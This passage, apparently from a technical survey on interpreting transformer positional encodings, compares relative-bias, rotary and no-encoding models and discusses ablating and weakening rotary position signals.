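| Relative bias | Each head's preferences by offset | One offset in one head | Content also affects attention |
| Rotary | Queries, keys and attention maps | Rotations by coordinate, head or block | The rotation rule shows nothing the model has learned |
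| No encoding | Hidden states and attention maps | The attention mask | The mask also controls which content a token can use |

A rotary head is hard to summarise with one map of offsets. Gibson points out that such a head could favour one word over another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones. Removing rotations or whole heads is often more informative. In small rotary models trained on an artificial task, *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) finds that removing one head in the first layer eliminates most of the accuracy, while removing any other head has little effect.

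Weakening a position signal is also harder in a rotary model. One can multiply a position table or a set of biases by 0.5, but a rotation has no size to reduce. Shi and colleagues instead mix each rotation with no rotation. The result is not a pure rotation, although they state that the mix preserves orthogonality, which would make it one. For example, an equal mix of no rotation and a half turn gives zero, which erases that pair of numbers, including the content they carry. Halving the angle avoids this problem because the result is still a rotation, which leaves the lengths of the queries and keys unchanged.
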